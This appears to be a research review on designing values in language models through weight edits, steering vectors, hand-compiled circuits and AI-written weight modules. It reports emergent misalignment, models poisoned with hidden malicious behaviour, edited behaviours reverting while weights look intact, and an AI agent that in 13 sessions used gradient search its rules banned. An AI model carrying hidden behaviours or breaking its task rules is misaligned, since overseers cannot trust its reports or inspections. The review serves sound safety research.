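Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, compared contrastive weight arithmetic with activation steering on selective refusal, which means refusing one kind of harmful request, such as requests for help with crime, while still answering harmless requests. They fine-tuned one copy of each model to refuse the harmful prompts and another to comply with them. In their own version of the method, they first estimated which parts of the feed-forward steps mattered most for refusal, then trained only those parts, which made up less than 5 percent of the weights. The table shows the share of prompts that two of their six models refused after edits aimed at crime.

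| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless | Gemma 3 4B, harmful | Gemma 3 4B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | 84.6% | 25.0% | 90.2% | 68.0% |
| Weight arithmetic | 86.0% | 15.4% | 83.0% | 3.0% |
| Weight arithmetic, selected parts only | 83.6% | 2.6% | 90.8% | 2.8% |

Steering produced more needless refusals than either kind of weight arithmetic in all six models. It is at a disadvantage because it adds the same refusal vector to every prompt. With a conditional version, which adds the vector only when a classifier flags the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B refused 1.8 percent of harmless prompts, but the smaller Llama 3.2 1B refused 48.6 percent. The restricted edit wasn't always reliable either, and got one Gemma model to refuse only 14.2 percent of questionable requests about health.

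The restricted edit for crime barely affected Llama 3.1 8B's general abilities. The model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 84.4 to 83.2 percent. Huang and colleagues also found almost no side effects on the same problems, but they report a score of 99.6 percent for the older Llama 3 8B before any edit. A score that high suggests that their marking was lenient and may have hidden some damage.

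Selective refusal is some evidence about values, because the model has to distinguish requests to refuse from requests to answer. But the edited model learned to begin its replies with standard phrases of refusal or compliance. Nobody tested whether it also avoided helping with crime when a larger task called for such help without a direct request.

### How weight edits differ from steering

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put both methods into one formula. A step in the network multiplies an activation h by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector b, and an edit turns this into

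output = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

The Δ's are the changes, and the m's set their strength. Activation steering changes only b, so it adds the same vector whatever the input. A change to W adds m₁ΔWh, which depends on the input, so a weight edit can affect some inputs more than others. In the worked example, ROME moved the three keys' outputs by 1, 0 and 0.6 times (−1,1), whereas steering would have moved all three by the full (−1,1).

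Editing weights also reduces a model's competence. Xu and colleagues tested trained weight changes, LoRA and steering vectors on questions about psychopathy, power-seeking and other concepts. Each question came with two matched answers, one that showed the trait and one that didn't. They measured the model's preference between the two answers, and the total probability it gave to either as a sign of whether it could still do the task. With all three methods, preference rose steadily and then levelled off as the strength of the intervention increased. Competence was highest near zero strength and declined as the strength moved away from zero in either direction.

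*First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) converts weight changes from fine-tuning into steering vectors. Kunda and colleagues calculate how fast a layer's activations would change as the weight change is scaled up from zero, then average that rate over many texts to get the vector. The vector approximates the effect of the weight change well if the rate stays about the same across texts and as the scale increases. They report that these vectors control behaviours, singly and in combination, more accurately than existing steering methods. If so, part of the advantage of weight arithmetic comes from the training that produced the weight change, rather than from applying the change to the weights.

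### Where an edit works and whether it lasts

Meng and colleagues found that edits generalised best in the middle layers, which their tracing had identified. Design requires confirmed predictions like this, and most steering methods can't provide them. But Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact to a place does not necessarily predict whether an edit there will succeed, as *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) recounts. The two findings are compatible if the middle layers are good places to edit most facts, whatever the tracing shows for a particular fact.

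How much training changes a layer is also a poor guide to how much that layer affects behaviour. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares two versions of a coding model that were trained towards different goals. Training had changed almost every layer by a similar amount, but when the researchers swapped layers between the versions, the middle half of the network accounted for the whole shift in behaviour. Kasliwal and colleagues found the parts relevant to refusal mostly in the early and final layers. Targeting those parts reduced needless refusals about crime in all six models, so locating a behaviour can be useful even when the location doesn't fully explain the behaviour.

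Removing a direction from a model's activations can have a very different effect from preventing its weights from changing along that direction. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), fine-tuning on a narrow task made a model misbehave broadly, in 26.7 percent of its replies. The researchers had already found a small set of directions in the original model that seemed related to its persona. Adding one of them to the original model made it misbehave more often than the fine-tuned model. When the researchers removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, no misaligned replies remained, but the model also failed to learn the narrow task properly. When they instead stopped certain weights from changing along the same directions, misbehaviour stayed at 26.6 percent. Changes in other weights had probably altered the inputs to the protected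 ones, producing the same activations.

This is troubling for a developer who wants to protect a value by guarding the weights she thinks contain it. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports a similar problem with edits that are already in place. The researchers wrote a steering direction into a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model. In some runs the behaviour mostly reverted, but fine-tuning never reversed more than 2 percent of the edit itself. Fine-tuning changed the weights more along the edited direction than along random ones, but about 93 percent of that change pointed away from what would have undone the edit. Anyone who inspected the edited weights would have found the edit nearly intact and might have wrongly concluded that the behaviour was too.

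### Storing a value like a fact

ROME relies on a subject's name producing roughly the same key wherever it appears. Situations that call for thrift, such as an expensive hotel, a broken printer or a wasteful piece of code, share no such name and would give quite different keys. A developer could insert an association for each, but the model would probably still be extravagant in situations she hadn't thought of, as ROME's trouble with reworded actions in CounterMoral suggests.

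She might do better to use something all these keys share. If training has given the model a direction that means roughly "there is money to be saved here", a rank-one edit could use that direction as its key. The edit would push the model towards thrift in proportion to how strongly each situation involved saving money, which neither ROME's usual edits nor a fixed steering vector can do. But this requires training to have already formed the direction, and none of these studies has found one for a value. The edit would also supply only the push, so how much comfort the model gives up to save 50 dollars would still depend on what the later layers do with it.

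Stored judgements could arguably add up to a value. People's moral views include many judgements about particular actions, and editing enough of these in a model might make it act much like one with a different value. But the edits might have changed only what the model believes about those actions. To tell a new value from new beliefs, researchers would have to edit judgements about some actions, then test whether the model takes quite different actions that only the new value would favour.

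## Components and edits written without training

The edits described so far use numbers from training or from a trained model's activations. Even ROME uses gradient descent in one step. The weights of a hand-built component come from a rule, so its author can say beforehand what each weight is for. Researchers first built such components in toy networks and then, in preprints from November 2026, added them to pretrained language models.

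### From a rule to weights

In 2021, Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, a programming language for describing what a transformer computes. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues introduced Tracr, which compiles RASP programs into the weights of small transformers, much as an ordinary compiler turns code into machine instructions. According to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), Lindner and colleagues meant Tracr as "a laboratory for interpretability". They wanted networks with known mechanisms, on which researchers could test their tools for understanding trained networks.

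For example, the network should mark the word "good" whenever "not" comes directly before it. Each word's vector has one entry that is 1 for "good" and 0 for any other word, and another that does the same for "not".

The rule needs information from the previous word, so it needs an attention head. The author sets the head's weights so that the word just before the current one gets a score of 100 and all others get 0. Attention turns these scores into shares that add up to 1, and with such a large gap the previous word gets practically the whole share. The head then copies that word's "not" entry into an empty place in the current word's vector. A single neuron does the rest:

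mark = max(0, "good" here + "not" just before − 1)

| Text | "good" here | "not" just before | Sum − 1 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not good | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| very good | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not bad | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| very bad | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The author knows everything about this network before running it, including where it will go wrong. It will miss "not very good" and "hardly good" because the rule doesn't cover them.

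### Circuits in pretrained models

Tracr's networks can't hold a conversation, and a circuit of this kind would stop working if copied into a model that can. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) attributes this to the way modern language models rescale each token's vector before processing it, by a factor that depends on the whole vector and can vary more than 250-fold. With a factor of 3, the neuron above would compute 3 + 0 − 1 = 2 for "very good" and mark it by mistake. With a factor of 0.4, it would compute 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2 for "not good" and miss it.

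To correct for this, Sah stores a reference number next to the data. The reference starts as 1, and the model multiplies it by the same unknown factor as everything else, so dividing by it cancels the factor. In the example, the neuron would subtract the reference instead of a fixed 1. It would then compute 3 + 0 − 3 = 0 for "very good" and 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 for "not good", and dividing by the reference would turn the 3 back into 1. Neurons don't divide, so Sah approximates the division with a row of neurons whose weights grow by a constant ratio. A change of scale only shifts the activity along the row, and the total stays almost the same. He proves that a single feed-forward step of the type these models use can't make a clean yes-or-no decision at every scale, so his circuits use two in a row.

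He also widened the residual stream to give the circuits their own entries, adding 1,140 in IBM's Granite 4.2 3B. He set all the weights from formulas, using no training examples. On 1,200 problems in six-digit addition, subtraction and multiplication, Granite got 99.17 percent right and Qwen 3.5 4B got all of them right. With a small add-on fine-tuned on 12,800 examples, the same two models got only 42.2 and 61.7 percent right, respectively. The circuits did not switch on in any of 11,134 texts that didn't call for them.

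Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, left the design work to an AI agent. He gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, access to the weights of two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-3-1B, and asked it to write in abilities that they lacked or had only in part. The agent could run the model at most 50 times, with up to 512 prompts each time. It was not allowed to compute gradients through the network or to fit any weight to the answers of example tasks. It added new attention heads and neurons to the existing layers, nearly all of them behind a gate:

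new output = original output + gate × output of the added part

The gate is exactly 0 unless the agent's chosen trigger is present, such as the fixed wording of a multiplication question. In 54 of 55 sessions, the agent did not change any of the original weights.

Rivadeneira Quintero began with addition. In one module, some heads measure the length of the two numbers and retrieve the digits that belong in the same column. Other components determine which columns produce a carry and which pass one on, and the final components output the next digit of the sum. The agent could run the models on numbers of up to 12 digits, but all ten modules correctly answered every test problem with numbers of up to 30 digits.

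The agent also reported a weakness that the test had not exposed. In 123,456 + 876,544, the last column produces a carry, and each of the other five columns adds up to 9 and passes it on. The modules can follow a carry through only a limited number of columns, and a run of five to eight like these, depending on the module, can make them fail. Random numbers seldom produce such a run. Knowing about a failure that nobody has observed is good evidence of understanding, and steering vectors have provided little evidence of this kind.

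For multiplication, the agent practised on numbers of up to 6 digits, and the modules were correct in every test up to 20 digits. For comparison, Rivadeneira Quintero fine-tuned a small add-on (a LoRA) on as many examples as the agent's budget allowed. The table includes a logic puzzle called web of lies, in both its usual wording and a reworded version.

| Task | Qwen, written module | Qwen, fine-tuned | Gemma, written module | Gemma, fine-tuned |
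|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, at lengths the original model couldn't do | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 2.1% |
| Web of lies | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Web of lies, reworded | 100% | 55.8% | 99.4% | 53.6% |

Fine-tuning worked about as well as the written modules on the puzzle in its usual form, but much of what the model learned depended on the wording.

The agent wrote modules for six of the 24 subtasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. Together they raised Qwen's score from 19.95 to 41.05, above the score of about 35 for a Qwen model with nearly five times as many weights. Gemma's score rose from 10.25 to 32.86. Results on the other 18 subtasks didn't change. Rivadeneira Quintero also found that the modules didn't change either model's predictions on 1,023,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, compared with the original model running at the same numerical precision. Fine-tuning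 changed those predictions in both models.

Sah's and Rivadeneira Quintero's papers are single-author preprints, so each set of results comes from one person's experiments. Rivadeneira Quintero took the unusual precaution of fixing the test questions, the success criteria and the sentences for reporting each outcome before his first session. This prevents an author from picking favourable results afterwards, but it is no substitute for replication by someone else.

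### Where the written modules fail

Five of the 50 sessions that went beyond addition reached a 12-hour limit without producing a module. Four of the 45 finished modules had small side effects, and the worst changed the model's most likely next word 44 times in 10,000.

Some modules also made mistakes when questions were reworded. Of the 35 puzzle modules, 29 still got everything right when the scenes, names and verbs changed. The worst dropped to 76.8 percent, on a task that requires tracking seven objects as people swap them. Gemma with all its modules scored 78.3 percent on reworded questions about whether a series of moves leads back to the start.

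The exact triggers also make the modules less useful. The addition module works only when the question follows its template, so it can't help with a sum inside a word problem. Rivadeneira Quintero calculated that even a perfect calculator for sums and differences would raise Qwen's score on one set of hard word problems by less than 5 points.

The web of lies puzzle asks whether the last person in a chain of claims tells the truth. For example, Anna tells the truth, Ben says that Anna lies, and Cara says that Ben lies. Cara tells the truth, as the last person does whenever the number of "lies" is even. The modules check for this by counting the words for lying. A typical module for Qwen needs 31 neurons and six attention heads. It solves the puzzle perfectly but has no bearing on whether the model itself tells the truth.

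These modules are much closer to design than steering vectors are. The agent knew the target beforehand, chose an algorithm for it and could say what each part would do. The modules take fairly little from training, mainly the way the model splits text into tokens, represents them and tracks their positions. How much the agent worked out by itself varied. For multiplication, its instructions included designs that had worked in earlier sessions, but for two of the puzzles they specified only what to compute. In 21 of the 55 sessions, a small numerical search also set some of the constants.

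### Weight-space programming

On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a blog post about a broader practice they call weight-space programming. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), which applies the idea to a real tractor, explains that a general-purpose language model reads and writes a network's weights directly, following a description in ordinary language instead of using gradient descent. Takehi and colleagues mainly used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It repaired a simulated car's driving network in a single reply, changing 3.5 percent of the weights.

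Their best-known result concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeated the same piece of reasoning on mathematics problems until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, describes the repair. Astra could inspect and change the weights with Python programs and run the model on practice problems for up to 50 rounds. It traced the loops to a direction that the feed-forward steps in layers 15 and 19 wrote into the residual stream. It then changed 131,072 of the roughly 800 million weights, or 0.016 percent, to weaken that signal.

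| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics answers cut off at the limit | 93% | 33.1% |

The last row explains most of the other results. The model could already solve many of these problems but seldom reached an answer. Takehi and colleagues tried the same thing with Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and its MATH-500 score rose from 6.8 percent to at most 7.7 percent. They concluded that weight-space programming can remove an obstacle to an ability the model already has, but can't necessarily create one. The corresponding edit for a value such as honesty would let a model act on honesty it already had.

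Rivadeneira Quintero's multiplication modules are an exception to that conclusion, since Qwen2.5-1.5B couldn't multiply long numbers even when it reasoned step by step. The difference is probably that multiplication has a known algorithm, which the agent could write into weights. Gemma's assorted algebra mistakes had no single cause to remove, and nobody had an algorithm to add that would fix them.

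Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* compares ordinary training to natural selection and Astra's edits to genetic engineering. The comparison fits the Qwen repair and its limits well. A genetic engineer also makes a small change to a system that natural selection built, often without understanding most of the system, and may have to try many changes before one works.

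### Whether search did the work

Critics asked how much of Astra's success came from trial and error. Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute summarise several objections that appeared within days of the post. Matthew Honnibal points out that only three of the experiments rely on raw weights alone. All the language-model experiments allowed Python, and the Qwen repair also allowed Astra to run the model. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, that session lasted about 20.3 hours, which leaves plenty of time for trial and error.

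Another critic, Pyke, found that Qwen's improvement shrinks sharply under different sampling settings. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) reports that the settings were the same before and after the edit, so the original comparison was fair. But if other settings also reduce the looping, an edit has less looping to fix.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, raises the same worry about any edit that improves a test score. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) adds to it by replacing the language model with a fixed procedure that edits weights without gradients and works on several kinds of network, including language models. If this procedure can find useful edits, then a useful edit alone is poor evidence that its maker understood the network. The Qwen repair is slightly better evidence of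 understanding, because Astra named a specific cause and the symptom expected from it became much rarer.

The results of Takehi and colleagues' experiments with games are harder to explain by search. They gave Astra the rules and code of Breakout, in which a paddle keeps a ball in play to knock out bricks, and asked it to write all 20,486 weights of a network that plays the game. Astra had to write them in one reply, without using tools or running the network. Its network scored 517. A network of the same shape that the researchers had trained for 500 million steps scored 25. Goworek and colleagues think this was a weak baseline, because better-tuned training has scored well over 600 in a similar setup.

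When Goworek and colleagues repeated the experiment three times, Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307. They also asked Astra for networks that could play mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout, which they had invented. These networks averaged 515. The network for normal Breakout scored almost nothing on either version, so Astra can't have been recalling weights from its training data.

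The original network has only 815 nonzero weights. Two units track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Goworek and colleagues gave the weights to two AI models, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each to turn them back into a Python program without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Another critic, Maier, objects that Astra merely compiled a program it had designed by hand. This description seems right, and Goworek and colleagues agree with it. But a network compiled from a deliberate plan is still designed, so the objection only limits how widely the method applies.

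The Breakout network also shows how inferring values from behaviour can go wrong. It only moves the paddle to where the ball will come down, and none of its weights uses the information about the bricks. But players score by hitting bricks, so someone who watched the network collect 500 points might think that it favours broken bricks.

### A test with limits on trial and error

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tried to separate analysis from search by limiting how often an AI agent may run the network it is working on, and by monitoring its calculations for forbidden runs. Their 42 tasks range from networks with 2,000 weights to language models with 7 billion. The score for an edit is

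score = gain × e<sup>−2.23 × damage</sup> × (1 − 0.1 × size of edit) × (1 − 0.1 × share of computing budget used)

Gain is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved, and damage is the loss on other tests. An edit that achieves 60 percent of the possible improvement but lowers results on other tests by 10 percent scores at most 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The table gives average scores for three models.

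| Kind of task | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Repairing networks | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.57 (9 of 13 tasks) |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Writing networks from nothing | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Compressing networks | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

In tests by Marasini and colleagues, the better models wrote small networks well, which agrees with the results on Breakout. The repair tasks, including one on sycophancy, were harder, and no agent's repair of a language model came close to a fix found by gradient descent. The true scores may be higher, because Marasini and colleagues gave zero to every run that set off their monitoring and haven't yet reviewed those runs.

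The third row covers tasks that test foresight. An agent has to decide whether the requested edit only unblocks an ability or would need knowledge that the model never acquired, and decline to edit in the second case. The Claude models did about as well as random guessing. A developer who asked such an agent to make a model kinder couldn't count on it to notice if the model lacked a suitable representation of kindness.

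In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), AI editors received a model's weights and 16 examples of a task, then edited the weights to make the model perform the task. The edits usually left the model's general language ability intact, but they didn't carry over to other wordings of the prompt. ROME's edits to moral judgements had a similar problem when the description of the action changed.

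### Finding sycophancy in the weights

In the experiment of theirs that is closest to values, Takehi and colleagues gave Astra two language models and asked which one was sycophantic. Ahmed recounts that Astra couldn't tell from the weights alone, but it succeeded once it could look at the models' attention patterns, which show what a model does while processing a text.

Astra could name the game that a small network plays. Goworek and colleagues confirmed this, but found that most of the information is in the first layer, where the weights form a map of the board that a person can also recognise on a simple heat map. A language model has no comparable map of when it flatters people. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games of their own, Astra recovered the layout of the board but mostly missed how the game worked, such as which action does what.

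Ahmed's own experiments suggest that an AI can seem to understand a network when it is partly relying on memory. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks that sort pictures into ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. Opus recognised the well-known dataset behind them, CIFAR-10. Ahmed then rearranged the outputs so that the vehicles were in positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus still worked out from the weights that these four belonged together, but it named them from memory, using the animals that normally go in those positions, and took the airplane for a bird. These were mostly single runs with one model, and Ahmed didn't test Astra. Still, someone who relied on an AI to find a network's honesty component would want to know whether its label came from the weights or from what such networks usually contain.

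Detecting that a model has a hidden behaviour seems to be easier than working out what the behaviour is. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of small language models, some of which had learned a hidden malicious behaviour. It picked out a model poisoned during its original training in 10 of 10 runs, and one poisoned by later training in 7 of 10, but it never found the trigger or described the behaviour. Detection alone could still be useful to an auditor, but a designer would need to know what the behaviour was.

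### Why values are harder to write than arithmetic

None of the components above implements a preference or a norm. Arithmetic has several advantages that values lack, so the agents' rapid progress on arithmetic and games may not extend to values.

Arithmetic has a complete specification. Two people who check a 20-digit product will agree on whether it is right, so Rivadeneira Quintero could mark thousands of answers automatically. People agree less about what honesty requires of a model that helps a novelist write a convincing liar or a doctor break bad news gently. Anyone writing an honesty component would have to settle such cases before writing any weights, which isn't necessary for an adder.

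Even where people agree, they may be unable to say how they recognise something, such as a handwritten 9. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that reads handwritten digits, in one reply and without access to any images. Astra's networks combined detectors for strokes, loops and regions of ink. On average they identified about 50 percent of digits correctly, but only 17 to 23 percent of the 9s. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82 percent right, and a trained network of the same size gets 97 percent. A better procedure might do much better, but a component meant to prevent harm has to recognise it first, and harm takes far more forms than a handwritten 9.

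A developer could leave the recognition of harm to the trained model. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, do this with a much simpler concept. They compiled a small story-writing network into added layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, and they prompt Qwen to judge whether each message asks for a story. If Qwen's score for "yes" is higher than its score for "no", the added layers take over. A developer could similarly prompt a model to judge whether a request would harm someone, and use its answer to switch on a hand-built component. Even if the developer understood the component perfectly, training would have determined what counts as harm. The story writer also shows that compiling a network doesn't require understanding it. Gradient descent produced its weights, and Chawla and Dhiman's compiler reproduces its calculations exactly without anyone knowing why it produces one word rather than another.

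With the concepts borrowed in this way, there might still be something important for the hand-built part to do. A thrifty model choosing between two hotels could apply the rule

take the cheaper hotel if money saved > w × comfort lost

where w is the price it will pay for one point of comfort. If the cheaper hotel saves 50 dollars and is 2 points less comfortable, the model takes it when w is 20 and refuses it when w is 30. Existing circuits can multiply and compare numbers, so a developer could set w exactly, and how much comfort is worth is a large part of what distinguishes thrifty people from extravagant ones. This would be a better case of designing a value than anything achieved with steering or ROME. But the points for comfort would have to come from the trained model, which might give a higher score to a hotel with a better-written advertisement. The rule would also have to be connected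 to every decision in which money matters, including those that don't look like a choice between two prices.

An honesty component would have to be active in most conversations, so it would lack another advantage of arithmetic. Rivadeneira Quintero could show that his modules left ordinary text alone, because their gates stay shut on it. The author of an honesty component would have to show that every change was one she wanted, since she couldn't prove it safe by showing that nothing had changed. One of the agent's early modules illustrates the difficulty. Its gate opened at every line break by mistake, and the module broke another one that kept track of objects.

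Some norms do have a complete specification and a clear trigger. A developer might want a model never to print a certain password, or always to stop working when an operator enters a certain code. Nothing in the experiments suggests that a gated component would handle such rules worse than it handles multiplication, and they could be useful. But they are narrower than values. A model that can't print the password could still spell it backwards or describe it letter by letter, which a model that valued keeping the secret would not do.

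## How much selection goes into making an edit

Even people who build a component by hand test it before keeping it. Whenever they keep one version because it performed better than another, they are selecting. The important questions are how much of this selection goes into an edit and what the tests measure.

### Where behaviour decides

To make a steering vector for thrift, a developer first needs examples of thrifty and extravagant answers. If she writes them herself, they don't depend on the model's behaviour, but often a model writes them and they then need sorting. For example, in *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to answer questions as an evil character, then had another model discard the answers that didn't fit.

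Computing the vector from the examples is plain subtraction. The developer then chooses a layer and a strength, usually by trying many combinations and keeping the one with the best score. If none works, she may rewrite the examples and start again. A reader who sees only the final vector can't tell how many others she discarded.

In a ROME edit, tracing can suggest which layer to edit, and a formula computes the new weights. But gradient descent produces the target output v*, so the model's answers influence every number in it. An AI agent that writes a module chooses the algorithm, and behaviour influences the module later, when the agent uses practice runs and validation scores to decide whether to keep a version or revise it.

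### Counting the candidates

If the developer tries 32 layers at 10 strengths each, she has 320 candidates. Keeping the one that does best on a quiz about saving money contributes at most

log₂(number of candidates) = log₂ 320 ≈ 8.3 bits

of selection. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Eight answers can single out one of 256 candidates, and nine can single out one of 512. The true figure is lower if several candidates would have been good enough. If 40 of the 320 would have satisfied her, the quiz only narrowed the field by a factor of eight, which is 3 bits. Repeating the search with four sets of examples would give her 1,280 candidates but raise the limit only to 10.3 bits.

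The developer's choice contains 8.3 bits, which is very little compared with training. A steering vector for Llama 2 7B Chat has 4,096 numbers, which take up 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, but she only chooses among ready-made vectors, whose contents come from activations that training shaped. Most of training concerns language and facts, so it is fairer to compare her choice with the part that concerns values. If human raters compare 100,000 pairs of answers, their verdicts contain up to 100,000 bits, about 12,000 times as much as her choice.

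But it takes only one bit to choose between two vectors, and that choice can determine whether an edit changes a value. Suppose that two of the 320 candidates would perform like this:

| Candidate | Thrifty answers in the quiz | Cheaper hotel booked |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12, strength 4 | 90% | 20% |
| Layer 17, strength 2 | 84% | 60% |

A developer who looks only at the quiz keeps the first vector, which makes the model sound thriftier but act less thrifty. Training had made both vectors available, and her test led her to choose the wrong one. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of flattery has the same structure.

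A vector could also score best by luck. If none of the 320 vectors had any effect and each score had a random error of about 2 points, the best one would still look nearly 6 points better than average. Testing the winner on new quiz questions would reveal a lucky score, but not the problem with the hotels, because the first vector would do well on the new questions too.

### An audit of agent-written modules

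Researchers seldom check how much searching went into an edit, but Rivadeneira Quintero did for his agent-written modules. The agent's manual banned gradients and numerical optimisers but allowed averages and other direct calculations. He set the audit criteria before opening any session's files. A separate AI agent then traced every weight in the modules from 55 sessions back to the code that computed it. The last column of the table leaves out the ten sessions on addition.

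| How the agent set the final weights | Sessions | Perfect validation score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation only | 27 | 20 of 21 |
| Small numerical search for some constants | 21 | 18 of 19 |
| Direct calculation, after trying and discarding a search | 7 | 5 of 5 |

No session fitted weights to the answers of task examples. The searches covered things such as how a component finds the right position in a text. In 13 sessions the search followed a gradient, which Rivadeneira Quintero admits broke the letter of the rule. In two modules, the agent tuned a component on practice questions without using their answers, and Rivadeneira Quintero left both modules out of the combined models. Modules made with a search did about as well as those made without one, so searching doesn't explain why they worked.

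Behaviour still influenced the modules in other ways. In finished sessions, the agent used between 5 and 34 of its 50 permitted runs, and it could ask for its score on validation problems that it never saw. Usually the score was perfect and the agent stopped. In one addition session, the score was 14 percent at 20 digits and 0 percent at 24, so the agent revised the module. The agent never asked more than four times in a session. If it used each score only to decide whether to stop or revise, these requests supplied at most 4 bits of information per session.

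That count leaves out selection between sessions, including the choice of which designs went into the manual. After an early module for tracking swapped objects did badly on reworded puzzles, Rivadeneira Quintero reclassified ten finished sessions as development, expanded the manual and ran a new round. He plans to release the session transcripts when a journal or conference publishes the paper, so outsiders can't yet repeat the audit.

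Selection does little harm here because the multiplication score measures exactly what the module is for. A module has to get a 20-digit product right to score well, but it can usually score well on thrift or honesty just by sounding thrifty or honest.

### Choosing what a model learns from an example

Developers can also use knowledge of internals during training. Goodfire, which sells interpretability technology, describes ordinary training as guess-and-check in its 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data or the rewards, and train again. Goodfire wants to look inside the model during training and choose what the model learns from each example, an approach it calls intentional design.

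The essay's example is a text that solves mathematics problems in pirate speech. Training on many such texts makes a model better at mathematics, but also makes it talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire estimates how strongly a text affects each feature of a sparse autoencoder:

effect on a feature = average over tokens of f × (d · g)

Here f is the feature's activity at a token, d is its direction, and g is the gradient in the residual stream. The features' labels then suggest which parts of the update concern mathematics and which concern pirates.

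The obvious next step is to delete the pirate part by projecting it out:

g′ = g − (g · d)d

where d has length 1. If the gradient is (3,1) and the pirate direction is (1,0), the result is (0,1), so the update no longer pushes along the pirate direction. Goodfire says this eventually fails because the model routes around the deletion. The error still falls whenever the model writes like a pirate, and it could learn to do so through other directions, such as one for old-fashioned English.

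The essay gives no measurements for this claim, but Grant and colleagues tried something similar. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on evil answers for one pass through the data, altering the gradient at every layer. GPT-4.1-mini then rated how evil the model's answers were, from 0 to 100.

| Change to the gradient along the "evil" direction | Evil rating |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0 |
| Removed | 89.6 |
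| Always pushed away from evil | 0.5 |
| Always pushed towards evil | 96.1 |

Removing the component made almost no difference, as expected from Goodfire's claim, although the experiment doesn't show which other directions took over. In the work on emergent misalignment, protecting weights along persona directions failed in much the same way. Pushing away from the trait worked, and the same changes along a random direction had no effect, so the direction matters. But pushing in either direction for more than one pass made the model incoherent.

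Goodfire therefore advises against fighting gradient descent. In its work on hallucinations, it rewards a model using a probe that reads the activations of a frozen copy. Training can't change the copy, so the model can earn more reward only by writing text that the copy represents differently. Goodfire reports that this reduced hallucinations through billions of tokens of training and that the probe could still detect them in the trained model. Using the copy's activations provides more information for scoring the model's text, but the training still selects whatever scores well.

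Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to wait for independent tests. The essay says that current techniques shape only relatively simple behaviours, and it rejects writing networks by hand. The goal is to let developers specify more than a model's outputs without specifying the whole program. In one version, a language model would read the features' labels and use written principles to decide what a second model should learn from each example. That would help developers foresee what the second model will learn, provided the labels were right.

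### Steering during training

Preventative steering, which the researchers who developed Anthropic's persona vectors also introduced, is one of the techniques that inspired Goodfire. The developer adds a vector for an unwanted trait while training the model on data that might teach it that trait, then removes the vector afterwards:

activation during training = h + εv

activation afterwards = h

Adding the evil vector during training can keep the model from learning to be evil. Suppose that fitting the data requires 3 units of evil at some layer and the model starts with none. Without the vector, the model would learn to produce all 3. If the vector supplies 3, the model doesn't need to learn any. If the vector supplies 5, training pushes the model's own activation down to −2, and the model is less evil than before once the vector is removed.

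Inoculation prompting works similarly but adds an instruction to show the trait. Grant and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They again rated evil from 0 to 100, but trained for three passes.

| Measurement after training | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil rating, moderately evil data | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Evil rating, intensely evil data | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
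| Shift of the model's own activations along the evil vector | +5.7 | −7.0 | +2.2 |
| Capital letters learned from evil data written in capitals | 99.4% | 50.8% | 54.8% |

The third row is consistent with the explanation above, since steering left the model with less evil in its activations than it started with. Steering also worked on a model that was already evil, lowering its rating by 61 points compared with undefended training. Prompting lowered it by less than 1 point. A random vector of the same length barely protected the model.

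The last row shows that both methods also kept the model from fully learning to write in capitals, which is harmless. To match the two methods, the researchers chose settings at which the model still produced about half of the capital letters. Stronger settings almost completely blocked both evil and capitals. So even for a method that relies on a model's internals, the researchers set the strength by observing the model's behaviour.

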